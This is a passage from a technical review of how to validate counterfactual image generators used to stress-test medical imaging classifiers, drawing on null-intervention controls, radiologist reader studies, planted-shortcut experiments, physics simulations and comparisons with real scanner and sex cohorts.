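Composition measures how much a null intervention changes the image, but a tester needs to know how much it changes the diagnosis. A small LPIPS error could lie in exactly the part of the lung that a pneumonia classifier uses, and a larger one could be irrelevant to it. The direct check is to run the diagnostic classifier on the images from the null intervention. With A for its score on a set of images,

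A<sub>edited</sub> − A<sub>original</sub> = (A<sub>null</sub> − A<sub>original</sub>) + (A<sub>edited</sub> − A<sub>null</sub>).

A null intervention passes the images through the generator without changing any attribute, so any difference from the originals must come from the generator. The difference between the null intervention and the counterfactual is the additional effect of the requested change. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.90 on the originals, 0.87 after a null intervention and 0.84 after a scanner change, half of the apparent loss is due to the generator. The tester should also count how many of the classifier's individual answers change after the null intervention.

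Such damage is a realistic possibility. When Xing and colleagues adapted only the flow to NIH images, they saw distortion around the lungs and a composition error of 0.092. The error was 0.015 after they also adapted the encoder and decoder. A classifier tested with the first version could have lost performance because of the distortion, regardless of which attribute the tester changed. The control should be even more useful for prompted editors such as RoentMod, which add fresh noise and redraw part of the picture even when the requested change is small.

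The control is uninformative for generators such as that of Roschewitz and colleagues, which return the original image exactly when no parent changes. Not all implementations are exact; Xing and colleagues' autoencoder has a composition error of 0.045. When the generator is exact, a tester can instead compare the decoder's direct outputs for the old and new parents, without adding back the detail that the decoder missed. Both images then lack the same fine detail, so the missing detail cannot explain a difference in the classifier's score. A tester can also change the scanner and then change it back. A fall in performance on the returned images would indicate damage, though two edits may do more harm than the single edit used in the test.

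Xing and colleagues used a different control when they audited effusion classifiers by changing the view. They flipped the original images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours, then checked how often the classifiers' predictions changed. This control shows whether a classifier reacts to any disturbance of the image. It doesn't isolate the generator's effect, because the control images never passed through the generator. Changing the view altered 11% of predictions even from a classifier whose training data had the lowest imposed correlation between view and effusion. Some of those changes may be responses to the view and others to traces of the generator. Running the same classifier on null-intervention images would help to separate the two.

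## What radiologists see in the images

A pseudo-oracle can accept an image that a doctor would reject at a glance, so several research groups have run reader studies, in which radiologists or other doctors judge the images. These studies mostly use images in which a generator has added or removed a disease.

### Four study designs

| Design | What readers do | What real images are for |
|---|---|---|
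| Discrimination | Say whether an image is real or synthetic, or pick the synthetic one out of two or three | Showing how often readers call a real image synthetic |
| Realism rating | Score how much an image looks like a real one, often from 1 to 5 | Showing what score a real image gets |
| Finding check | Report which diseases they see, without knowing which one the tester requested | Showing what was visible before the edit, and how often readers report a disease by mistake |
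| Follow-up comparison | Compare the edited image with a later real image of the same patient, who has since developed the disease | Serving as the standard of comparison |

The percentage of synthetic images that readers recognise means little unless they also rate real images, because some readers call almost everything real. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists recognised only 19% of synthetic MRI scans of pituitary tumours, but they also called 17% of the real scans synthetic. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (19%) and specificity (83%), allows for this tendency and was 51%, about the same as guessing. If the readers had called none of the real scans synthetic, the same 19% would have meant that they could recognise some of the synthetic ones.

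### Telling edited X-rays from real ones

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The generators made diseased chest X-rays either from a written description alone or by editing a normal radiograph. Four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real images one at a time. They labelled as synthetic 56.1% of the images made from text, 34.0% of the edited images and 7.6% of the real ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 63% on the edited images.

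Each radiologist then compared every edited image they had missed with a real radiograph of the same disease from a different patient. They picked out the synthetic image in 79% of pairs for gpt-image-2 and 84% for the Gemini model, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual results ranged from 61% to 98%. An edited image that looks real on its own can therefore still contain visible traces of the generator, and a diagnostic classifier might respond to them.

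The radiologists were also less likely to recognise that an image was synthetic when it showed a man rather than a woman, with an odds ratio of 0.75 after adjustment for disease and age. If a generator produces less convincing images of women, a classifier's lower score on those images in a test comparing the sexes may partly reflect image quality.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study with more readers. Seventeen radiologists from six countries tried to tell real chest X-rays from ones that RoentGen, the generator inside RoentMod, had made from scratch. Their individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%, and years of experience made no difference. They also judged a separate set that included X-rays made with ChatGPT. Before they knew the purpose of the study, only 41% noticed AI-generated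 images when asked whether they had seen anything unusual. Once they knew, their mean accuracy was 75%. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, they diagnosed about 92% of both real and fake images correctly. An X-ray can therefore show a disease clearly and still be recognisable as synthetic.

Only one of these discrimination studies used the type of generator that researchers have used for scanner changes. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the disease in chest X-rays with a hierarchical autoencoder inside a structural causal model. The readers were 42 medical students and doctors recruited online, not a panel of radiologists. They saw a real image next to an altered version, knew which diagnosis each showed, and moved a slider towards the one they thought was real.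 The average score was 67.4 out of 100, where 50 means undecided. The readers also diagnosed real images more accurately than generated ones. Experienced radiologists might notice more faults, since these readers scored only 61.9 on the first set of diagnostic questions.

### RoentMod's two readers

Cooke and colleagues had a radiologist and a radiology resident read 800 edited X-rays, 400 each. RoentMod made these images from 100 radiographs with no documented abnormality, using eight prompts for each. The readers did not know the prompts. They marked each of eight findings as present, absent or unsure, and could add written comments.

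The readers found the requested disease in 89% of images for the pneumonia prompt, 92% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 93% for pleural effusion, 97% for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), and 99% for both hernia and lung mass. The rates were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), but the two readers' results differed for these, and Cooke and colleagues dropped both prompts from their later tests.

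The readers also reported diseases that were not in the prompts. They reported cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in 92% of the images prompted for oedema, which is medically plausible because a weak heart often causes oedema. But they also reported it in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other prompts. If a classifier reports an enlarged heart in an image prompted only for pneumonia, it may therefore be right. The readers did not assess the 100 original radiographs, so it is unclear how many of the enlarged hearts RoentMod introduced. Some may have been borderline before the edit, and the readers may have been quick to report enlargement.

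Cooke and colleagues report that 745 of the 800 images, or 93%, looked realistic. The readers did not rate realism, which weakens this evidence. Instead, the researchers reviewed the written comments afterwards and counted an image as realistic unless the comments indicated that it was artificial. The ChatGPT experiment shows that many radiologists don't mention that images are synthetic unless they know to look for them. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out real images may have made their results too optimistic. Only one reader assessed each image, so the study does not show how often two readers would agree.

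The paper's abstract includes preservation of the patient's anatomy among the results of the reader studies, but Cooke and colleagues measured it with three neural networks. They took real follow-up X-rays of patients who had developed one of the diseases within two years, and tested whether the edited image or the follow-up was closer to the patient's original. The edited images were closer according to one network and the follow-ups according to the other two, although on one of those two the difference was small for most diseases. A follow-up is also a lenient standard, because in two years a patient may gain weight or stand differently.

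### Mammograms with the lesion removed

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, did include real images. Their diffusion model replaces the tissue inside a box around a lesion with healthy-looking tissue and keeps the rest of the breast. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these counterfactuals and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The radiologist scored each image from 1 to 5, first for the realism of the whole image and then for how healthy the tissue in the box looked.

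The counterfactuals scored slightly lower than the real mammograms on both questions, but even the real ones often scored only 2 or 3 on realism. The radiologist criticised the original collection for low contrast, unrealistic-looking soft tissue and incomplete views of the breast. Without the 30 real images for comparison, a reader would have blamed the generator for scores of 2 and 3.

Real controls also need the same processing as synthetic ones. Garcia and colleagues generated their synthetic images at 512 by 512 pixels and then enlarged them to 1520 by 912. Enlarging an image does not restore lost detail, so readers could recognise a synthetic image by its softness if the real ones had kept their full resolution.

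In a second assessment, six radiologists rated 100 synthetic images, with two or three ratings for each. The larger the edited area, the less realistic the image tended to look. Images of extremely dense breasts got the best ratings. Garcia and colleagues suggest this may be because dense breasts were more common in the training data. But the assessment included no real images, so the radiologists might have rated real mammograms of dense breasts higher too.

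### Two kinds of retinal image

A study of eye images shows that the same method can succeed on one type of image and fail on another. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion models to add or remove disease in fundus photographs, which are colour pictures of the back of the eye, and in optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show a cross-section through the retina's layers. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed sets of two real images and one counterfactual, with up to 20 seconds per set to find the counterfactual.

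For fundus photographs, they were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If readers truly recognise a share p of the counterfactuals and guess the rest, the share of correct answers is

p + (1 − p)/3.

A result of 36.3% corresponds to a p of about 4%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 41.1%, corresponds to about 12%. The ophthalmologists did better than chance on every category of OCT image. They identified 66.7% of the counterfactuals that made a diseased retina look healthy, which corresponds to a p of 50%.

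The size of the changes, as well as the type of image, may explain this gap. Most of the diseased OCT scans showed advanced disease, so the generator had to change more than in the fundus photographs, where lesions were mostly small and local. In the OCT scans, it filled cavities in the retina with normal-looking tissue but did not correct the thickness of the layers. As with the mammograms, larger changes were harder to make convincing. These results are a poor guide to how real a scanner change would look, because it affects the whole image but does not have to move any anatomy.

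Ilanchezian and colleagues also had five ophthalmologists grade 20 real and 20 counterfactual fundus photographs for diabetic eye disease. The ophthalmologists graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly. However, the researchers had picked counterfactuals that more than five participants in the earlier test had taken for real, so the result applies to their more convincing images. The sample was also small. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65, and the lower end would mean an accuracy of about 64% on counterfactuals.

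### Realistic images can still give wrong test results

Few studies allow a comparison of realism ratings with test results. One that does is *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), in which three generators produced chest X-rays from scratch for stated combinations of age, sex and race. Two radiologists rated the realism of images of groups that the researchers had left out of training. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested a diagnostic classifier on synthetic and real images from the same mix of groups and measured how far the results on synthetic images were from those on real images.

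| Generator | Mean realism, 1 to 5 | Error in the rate of missed disease | Error in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | 0.284 | 0.066 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | 0.235 | 0.059 |

The radiologists found FairDiffusion's images almost as realistic as CompDiff's and much more realistic than RoentGen-v2's, but FairDiffusion's test results were the least accurate of the three, slightly worse than RoentGen-v2's. The comparison is rough because the classifier test used a single classifier and covered all groups, including those present in training. Still, it is a reason not to choose a generator for stress testing by its realism scores.

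The radiologists also scored how well each image matched its clinical description, from −2 to +2. Real images scored only 0.75, which makes CompDiff's 0.47 look less poor, but the score for real images is imprecise because it comes from only 12 ratings.

### Changes that readers cannot see

Tiny changes to an image, chosen to mislead a classifier, can reverse its answer while a person sees no difference. Ilanchezian and colleagues had a related problem when they used an ordinary classifier to guide their generator, because the lesions it added to images of healthy eyes were often barely noticeable. The lesions became clearly visible only after the team added a second classifier, trained to resist such tiny changes.

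Some hierarchical autoencoders receive extra training with classifiers, which could cause the same problem. The generator might learn to produce images that the pseudo-oracle labels as showing an effusion, even though they contain no convincing one. Radiologists can detect this failure because they will report no effusion in those images. But an image that looks right to them could still contain an invisible trace that affects the diagnostic classifier, a limitation that Cooke and colleagues acknowledge for RoentMod. The null-intervention control is better suited to finding such traces.

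Race is even harder for radiologists to check. They cannot recognise a patient's ethnicity from a chest X-ray, as *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes, so they cannot tell whether an edit of recorded race has worked.

### No reader study of scanner, sex or age changes

No published study appears to have asked radiologists to judge counterfactual changes of scanner, sex or age. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, but they did not edit real patients' images, and the readers did not judge whether the patients looked the requested age or sex. For scanner changes, the evidence that the images look right therefore comes from automatic measurements and the researchers' own inspection.

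Radiologists may be able to judge scanner differences by eye. The radiology resident interviewed for *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* named the scanner as the main source of variety among X-rays, because manufacturers process images differently, which changes their texture. However, asking radiologists whether a counterfactual looks real would not be enough, since an unchanged original would also pass.

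A more useful study would show radiologists two real mammograms from a Senograph 2000D and one from a Selenia Dimensions that a generator had converted to look like a 2000D image, and ask them to pick the odd one out. In some trials, the third image should be an unconverted Dimensions mammogram, to check whether the radiologists can tell the two machines apart. The same radiologists could also rate breast density on the original and converted versions in separate sessions, and rate some originals twice. If their ratings changed more often after conversion than between two readings of the same image, the original density label would not be safe to use for the converted image.

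## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Automatic measurements and radiologists' judgements assess the images, but they do not show whether a stress test leads to the right conclusion about a classifier. Researchers can check this by building the answer into an experiment. They train one classifier to rely on a known shortcut and a sounder one that has less reason to, then run both on the same altered images. A useful test should show a large drop in performance for the flawed classifier and little or none for the sounder one. Researchers can also simulate the X-ray examination, so that they know the patient's anatomy and the machine's settings exactly.

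### Three flawed models

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit, their two-mask image editor, to test flawed and sounder models on three tasks. For COVID-19 detection, they trained the flawed model on positive X-rays from BIMCV, a Spanish collection, and negative X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, an American one. The collections differ in field of view and in the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, so a detector can tell them apart without using any sign of disease. They trained the sounder model only on BIMCV images, both with and without COVID-19. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images and kept everything outside the diseased areas. The right answer for these edited images is "no COVID-19", although they otherwise resemble the flawed model's positive training images.

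The flawed pneumothorax classifier was trained on CANDID-PTX, where chest drains rarely appear without a pneumothorax. The sounder one was trained on another dataset, SIIM-ACR, and was also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain. The edited images show a drain but no pneumothorax.

The remaining task was to trace the outline of the lungs. The flawed program had trained on 911 X-rays of mostly healthy patients, and the sounder one on 169,206 X-rays with a variety of abnormalities. RadEdit added a pacemaker, pulmonary oedema or consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) to X-rays of healthy chests, and the original outlines served as the right answer. The score is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the traced area and B is the true one. The table multiplies it by 100, so a perfect match is 100.

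| Task | Flawed model, real images | Flawed model, edited images | Sounder model, real images | Sounder model, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, accuracy | 99.1% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, accuracy | 93.3% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Lungs with pacemaker, Dice | 97.4 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| Lungs with consolidation, Dice | 97.4 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| Lungs with oedema, Dice | 97.4 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 93.9 |

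The falls in accuracy compare two different measures. The edited COVID-19 set (2,774 images) and the edited pneumothorax set (629) contain only images without the disease, so accuracy on them equals specificity. The real test sets also contain diseased images, so their accuracy depends on sensitivity as well.

For the flawed COVID-19 detector, this makes little difference. Its test set of real images had 384 with the disease and 500 without, so an accuracy of 99.1% means about eight errors. Even if all eight were false alarms, its specificity on real images would be about 98.4%, so the fall to 5.5% is genuine.

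The sounder detector's small change in score, from 74.4% to 76.0%, could hide a large change in specificity. An accuracy of 74.4% on that test set is compatible with a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 54%, in which case specificity fell by 14 points on the edited images, or with a specificity of 65% and a sensitivity of 87%, in which case it rose by 11. The similar scores therefore do not establish that the edits are good, although Pérez-García and colleagues take them as a sign that they are. The comparison between the two detectors on the same edited images (5.5% against 76.0%) is sound, as is the one between the pneumothorax classifiers (17.9% against 81.7%).

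The lung experiment does not have this difficulty, because the Dice coefficient means the same thing on both sets. The stress test also changed the ranking here. The flawed program scored 1.9 points higher than the sounder one on the real images, most of which showed healthy patients, but 2.3 points lower on chests with an added pacemaker, because it traced around the device. The gap is wider when measured by the distance between the traced and true borders. With pacemakers, that distance rose from 6.1 to 49.8 for the flawed program and from 11.6 to 29.5 for the sounder one.

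### What the sounder model can rule out

The sounder model is a control. If RadEdit damaged the images in a way that would mislead any model, the sounder one should fail too. Pérez-García and colleagues showed that this control can detect bad editing. They used LANCE, an editor that takes a prompt but no masks, to add oedema to the same healthy chest X-rays, then ran the sounder lung model on the results. Its Dice score fell by 15 to 17 points, compared with 1.6 points on RadEdit's images. LANCE had moved the lung borders, so the original outlines no longer matched them. A tester who relied on LANCE would have wrongly attributed the drop to the lung model.

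The control is less able to rule out damage that affects only one of the two models. The pneumothorax classifiers differ in network design and training task as well as training data, so they may respond to different details. Some edits were also possibly incomplete. The experts' outlines often left out the border of the pneumothorax, and the researchers enlarged them by five pixels before editing. If a rim of the pneumothorax still remained in some images, a classifier that detected it would be correct. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the sounder classifier's lower score, 81.7%, to a milder form of the same reliance on drains. Leftover disease and the switch from accuracy to specificity could also contribute.

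In the COVID-19 experiment, the most likely side effect of the editing would have made the flawed detector look better than it was. RadEdit's diffusion model was trained on MIMIC-CXR and two other American collections, and Pérez-García and colleagues suspect that editing images from elsewhere makes them look more like the training images. If the edited BIMCV images did look more like MIMIC-CXR images, they should have been easier for the flawed detector to classify as "no COVID-19", but it still misclassified almost all of them.

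BIMCV's test portion has only 384 images with COVID-19, but the researchers used 2,774 edited ones. Unless they edited each original several times, most of the originals came from the data on which both detectors had trained, where they were labelled "COVID-19". A network that had memorised an original might repeat that answer for the edited copy. This could make both detectors' scores too low, but it is unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between them. In the lung experiment, training on the originals would instead raise the score. There were only 115 real test images and 744 with an added pacemaker, so the flawed program had probably trained on most of the healthy originals and their outlines. Its score still fell more than the sounder program's.

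Real images could have provided a further check. The flawed COVID-19 detector had never trained on BIMCV's 1,914 images without the disease, so its false alarms on them could have been compared with the 5.5% result on synthetic images. For pneumothorax, the real test set contained 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. That is too few for a precise figure, but if the synthetic results are right, the flawed classifier should be correct on about 3 of them and the sounder one on about 13. The paper reports neither comparison. It cites an earlier study by Rueckel and colleagues, who found on real images that pneumothorax classifiers do significantly worse when a drain is present without the disease, which independently supports the direction of the effect.

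The specificity of 17.9% also doesn't predict how the classifier would perform in a hospital, because every edited image breaks the link between drain and disease, whereas only 1% of the images in CANDID-PTX do. If the classifier's accuracy fell by 75 points on 1% of patients and stayed the same on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by less than one point. Those patients matter, because doctors need to know whether treatment has worked, but the overall effect depends on how many of them a hospital sees.

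### A shortcut of adjustable strength

Xing and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same network on ten different selections of NIH chest X-rays, each containing between 4,945 and 5,904 images. They planted a correlation between pleural effusion and the view (posteroanterior or anteroposterior). In the most biased selection, 81.0% of the posteroanterior images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the anteroposterior ones. They then used RadCF to change the view of every test image and counted how often the classifier changed its answer about effusion. Changing the view does not change whether a patient has an effusion, so a perfect classifier given perfect counterfactuals would never change its answer.

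The share of changed answers rose from 11% with no planted bias to 47% with the strongest. Control images, which were flipped, shifted or recoloured originals, showed no such rise, so the effect was specific to the images with a changed view. Xing and colleagues call the rise monotonic, but the rank correlation between bias and changed answers was 0.94, and an increase at every step would give 1. At least two levels must have been out of order, so the test separates strong from weak shortcuts more reliably than it separates shortcuts of similar strength.

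Over the same ten classifiers, the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Xing and colleagues conclude that standard measures miss the shortcut, but the AUC did fall as the bias grew. Going by the size of the selections, sorting the images in the most biased one by view alone gives an AUC of 0.96. A classifier that relied on the view should have scored about as well on test images with the same bias, so the test images were probably much less biased. A developer whose test set comes from the same source as the training data would be worse off than in this experiment, because the shortcut would raise the AUC.

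### Changed answers without a planted shortcut

The stress test registered 11% at the lowest level, even though nobody had deliberately introduced a flaw. Several things could have contributed to this.

Some of it may be a real, weak shortcut. The "unbiased" selection was not fully balanced, since 17.9% of its posteroanterior images showed an effusion, compared with 9.9% of the anteroposterior ones. Predicting effusion from the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.58.

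RadCF may also have changed the effusion by accident. In the main experiments with RadCF, a classifier trained on real images gave a different effusion status in about a quarter of cases after the view was changed. Where an effusion had really appeared or disappeared, the audited classifier was right to change its answer. Small disturbances and traces of the generator may explain some of the other changed answers. A null intervention would help to separate these causes, as would having a radiologist read a sample of the images for which the answer changed.

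Performance on the counterfactuals shows the same background effect. In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues retrained the classifier at three levels of bias and measured its AUC before and after the change of view.

| Planted bias | Answers that changed | AUC, real images | AUC, changed view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.841 | 0.748 | −0.093 |
| Medium | 25% | 0.816 | 0.663 | −0.153 |
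| Strongest | 59% | 0.703 | 0.531 | −0.172 |

The loss was already 0.093 without any planted bias, so more than half of the largest loss, 0.172, would probably have occurred anyway. A tester who saw only the bottom row would attribute all of it to the shortcut. The share of changed answers separates the levels of bias better, but it is not stable either. At the same levels of bias, it was 7% and 59% in this experiment and 11% and 47% in the other. When the researchers trained on the unbiased selection with extra copies of the rarer combinations of view and effusion, the share rose to 21%, close to the figure for medium bias. So no single percentage can be the threshold for calling a classifier flawed. A tester needs a comparison model, ideally one that differs from the audited model only in the suspected shortcut.

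### Simulating the examination itself

The flaws planted in the experiments above are known, but the images still come from a generator with unknown errors. A physics simulation removes that uncertainty. It starts with a digital breast made of fat, glandular tissue, ducts, ligaments and blood vessels. The program compresses the breast as a mammography machine would, then follows simulated X-ray photons through it to a model of the detector. The researcher can then image the same breast again with one setting changed. The second image is a true counterfactual within the simulated world, because the anatomy is the same and the researcher set the change directly.

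*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) describes M-SYNTH, a public dataset from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built with this method. The dataset contains 1,200 digital breasts, 300 in each of four density categories. Half of the breasts have a mass, and the masses vary in size and density. A simulated machine resembling a Siemens Mammomat Inspiration images the breasts at five doses, from 20% to 100% of the recommended level.

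The researchers trained networks to detect the masses. As radiologists would expect, larger and denser masses were easier to find, and detection was mostly hardest in dense breasts. The findings on dose are less clear. The researchers call the effect minimal in the results section, but in the abstract they report that performance drops at lower exposure and yet peaks below the recommended dose. Each test set had only 50 images, so small differences could be due to chance. The networks received images of 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking a mammogram to that size averages out much of the noise that a low dose adds. A minimal effect would therefore not show that dose is unimportant for a detector that works at full resolution.

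Sizikova and colleagues also trained a network on 410 real mammograms from INbreast, a Portuguese collection, and tested it on M-SYNTH. It scored lower than the networks trained on simulated images, but its performance rose and fell with the size and density of the masses in much the same way. The lower scores show that simulated and real images still differ, although the researchers had not matched the dose or machine settings. They warn that the results may not indicate absolute performance, or even trends, in the real world.

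*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 9,000 examples, each pairing an ordinary mammogram with a tomosynthesis scan of the same digital breast. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices. Wiedeman and colleagues prefer simulation to generative models because a generator can learn only what its training images show, may repeat their biases, and makes errors of its own. They cite a study in which generative adversarial networks trained on simulated medical images failed to reproduce several clinically relevant features. Those researchers could detect the failure because they knew how the simulated images were made.

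The same approach could test a counterfactual generator directly. Researchers could simulate one group of breasts on machine A and another on machine B, train the generator on these unpaired images, and compare its counterfactuals with the true images of the same breasts on the other machine. They could also check whether a classifier has the same loss on the counterfactuals as on the true images. According to the theory of identification, real training data lack this comparison. M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH do not include such an experiment, and M-SYNTH simulates only one machine. In heart imaging, *ISIT-GEN* (2025) simulated the same virtual patients on different scanners to test how well a method called CTLESS transfers between them. Its scans record radiation from a tracer inside the body, so its results do not apply to X-rays, but the same experimental design would work for them.

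### A simulated trial and a real one

In a simulation, the researcher knows the truth about the simulated patients, but they may not resemble real ones. *In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis* cites earlier studies that found the FDA's simulated images close to real ones in grey levels, contrast and texture. As with generated images, this similarity does not guarantee correct test results.

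*Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) reports a more demanding check, which repeated a real clinical trial on a computer. In the real trial, 326 women had both mammography and tomosynthesis, and 31 radiologists read the images. The simulated trial, called VICTRE, had 2,986 virtual patients and 30 computational readers, statistical programs that scored small image regions with or without a lesion.

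| | Simulated trial | Real trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Gain for masses | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Gain for microcalcifications | 0.027 | −0.047 |

The simulation predicted the overall direction correctly, and the size of the gain was close. The two gains differ by 0.016, less than their combined standard error of about 0.018. The absolute scores were much too high, even though the researchers had adjusted the lesions so that mammography scores would match published results. They made these adjustments without looking at the tomosynthesis results, so the gain was a genuine prediction. A comparison between two techniques can be accurate even when both scores are wrong, because some errors affect both techniques and cancel out.

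For microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), tomosynthesis showed a gain in the simulation and a loss in the real trial. The real result has a standard error of 0.032, so it is compatible with no effect. However, the gap between the two trials is more than twice the combined standard error, which would seldom happen by chance. Badano and colleagues suggest that the simulated deposits may look too sharp because virtual patients do not move. They regard the trials as consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with microcalcifications in both. The trials do rank the two lesion types the same way, but their results are opposite on whether tomosynthesis improves the detection of microcalcifications. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* mentions a trial of the two techniques with more than 100,000 patients, which should provide a firmer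 comparison.

VICTRE shows that a simulation can predict an average effect well and still be wrong about a subgroup. It tested a change of imaging technique with simple computational readers, so it does not validate counterfactual images or the testing of neural networks.

### Imaging the same patient twice

The real trial also shows that researchers can sometimes obtain two X-ray examinations of the same person, although Sizikova and colleagues write that imaging a patient repeatedly with X-rays for such tests would be unethical. The women in the trial gave written consent to a second exposure. A regulatory decision about a new technique justified that exposure, but checking a generator would be harder to justify. The trial used two techniques on one type of machine, so its images could not show how a Selenia Dimensions mammogram would have looked on a Senograph 2000D.

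Researchers can image a phantom, an object built to imitate the body in an X-ray, on as many machines as they like without exposing a patient to radiation, and it can stay in position between exposures on each machine. This would let them directly check contrast, sharpness and noise after a simulated change of scanner. But a generator trained on patient images may handle a phantom badly, and success on a phantom would not show that a faint pneumonia remains visible after the simulated change. Magnetic resonance imaging uses no X-rays, so volunteers can be scanned on several machines, but the results would apply to a different kind of image.

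Such a comparison also needs repeat images from the same machine. Posture, breathing and breast compression vary between examinations, so even a perfect counterfactual would differ from the second real image. If the counterfactual differs from the real image on the new machine no more than two images from one machine differ from each other, the experiment can't detect any remaining error. The researchers should also run the classifier on both real images and the counterfactual.

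### Which of the five claims gain support

These experiments best support the claim of sensitivity. Xing and colleagues varied only the training data, and the classifier responded more to a changed view as the planted link between view and disease grew stronger. The RadEdit experiments show that the method can also expose a shortcut confined to a small part of the image, such as a chest drain.

In every experiment with a planted flaw, the altered images were expected to make the flawed model perform worse. A generator that damaged whatever the model relied on could have produced the same result. An experiment in which the flawed model should improve would be more convincing. For example, researchers could add a drain to images of untreated pneumothorax. The flawed classifier should then detect the disease more often, while the sounder classifier's detection rate should hardly change.

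The tests can rank a badly flawed model below a much sounder one. Buyers usually have to choose between models whose differences are smaller and less obvious, and the swapped levels in the RadCF experiment suggest that the tests will rank those models less reliably. The planted-flaw experiments do not measure performance in deployment. They also do not support claims about the size of an effect, because researchers chose the strength of the shortcut and the generator caused losses even without one.

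A planted flaw is also easier to test for because the tester already knows which attribute to change. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must first study the training data and guess how a model might fail. A model can pass every test for scanner, view and drains and still depend on an attribute that nobody thought to change.

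## Comparison with real patients from the other scanner or group

Experiments with planted flaws show that a stress test can expose a fault, but they don't show that its result matches what happens with real patients. Checking this requires labeled images of real patients from the other scanner or group, which hospitals usually lack. Stammel and colleagues used two datasets that include such images, PadChest for chest X-rays and EMBED for mammograms. They compared how much each classifier's performance changed on counterfactual images with how much it changed on real ones.

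### How the comparison worked

On PadChest, the researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on one group only, such as images from Philips machines or images of women, and tested them on the opposite group. They also changed both attributes at once, so a classifier trained on images of men from Philips machines was tested on images of women from Imaging Dynamics machines. On EMBED, they trained breast density classifiers on images from the Selenia Dimensions and tested them on images from the Senograph 2000D, the Lorad Selenia and the Clearview CSm. They trained three network designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) from three random seeds each, which gives nine classifiers per training group.

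The groups differ in more than scanner or sex. Pneumonia appears on 6.1% of the PadChest test images from one manufacturer's machines and 2.0% of those from the other's, and average precision depends on prevalence. Stammel and colleagues therefore discarded target images until the mix of pneumonia and age (in four bands) matched that of the in-distribution test set. For mammograms, they matched the four density categories. They did not match severity of illness, body size or the department that ordered the image, so a real "scanner" shift may include differences in these.

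The researchers trained a separate generator, a hierarchical autoencoder, for each collection. The generators were trained on images from every group in the experiment, including images from the target scanners, labeled by scanner and, for X-rays, by sex. The training data included no pneumonia or breast density labels and no test patients. Each counterfactual test set had the same size and label mix as the matching real cohort.

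The comparison also included five classical perturbations of the in-distribution test set, each at one fixed strength: gamma 1.7, contrast 1.7, brightness 1.5, sharpness 2.5, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The classifiers were trained with random colour changes and blurring, which probably made them more robust to some of these perturbations.

The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the synthetic and real performance shifts across nine classifiers. The X-ray figures are in average precision and the mammography figures are in AUC.

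| Target cohort | Real images (with pneumonia) | Counterfactual images | Best of the five perturbations | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 6,179 (121) | 0.017 | 0.041, sharpness | 0.045 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 2,542 (153) | 0.032 | 0.031, blur | 0.086 |
| Men | 7,661 (247) | 0.013 | 0.018, brightness | 0.027 |
| Women | 5,972 (240) | 0.011 | 0.017, gamma | 0.037 |
| Men, Philips | 3,062 (61) | 0.003 | 0.016, blur | 0.023 |
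| Women, Philips | 2,958 (54) | 0.008 | 0.011, brightness | 0.018 |
| Men, Imaging Dynamics | 1,656 (83) | 0.009 | 0.013, brightness | 0.044 |
| Women, Imaging Dynamics | 910 (65) | 0.032 | 0.083, sharpness | 0.122 |
| Senograph 2000D | 1,374 | 0.031 | 0.033, gamma | 0.040 |
| Lorad Selenia | 1,860 | 0.007 | 0.004, contrast, sharpness or blur | 0.006 |
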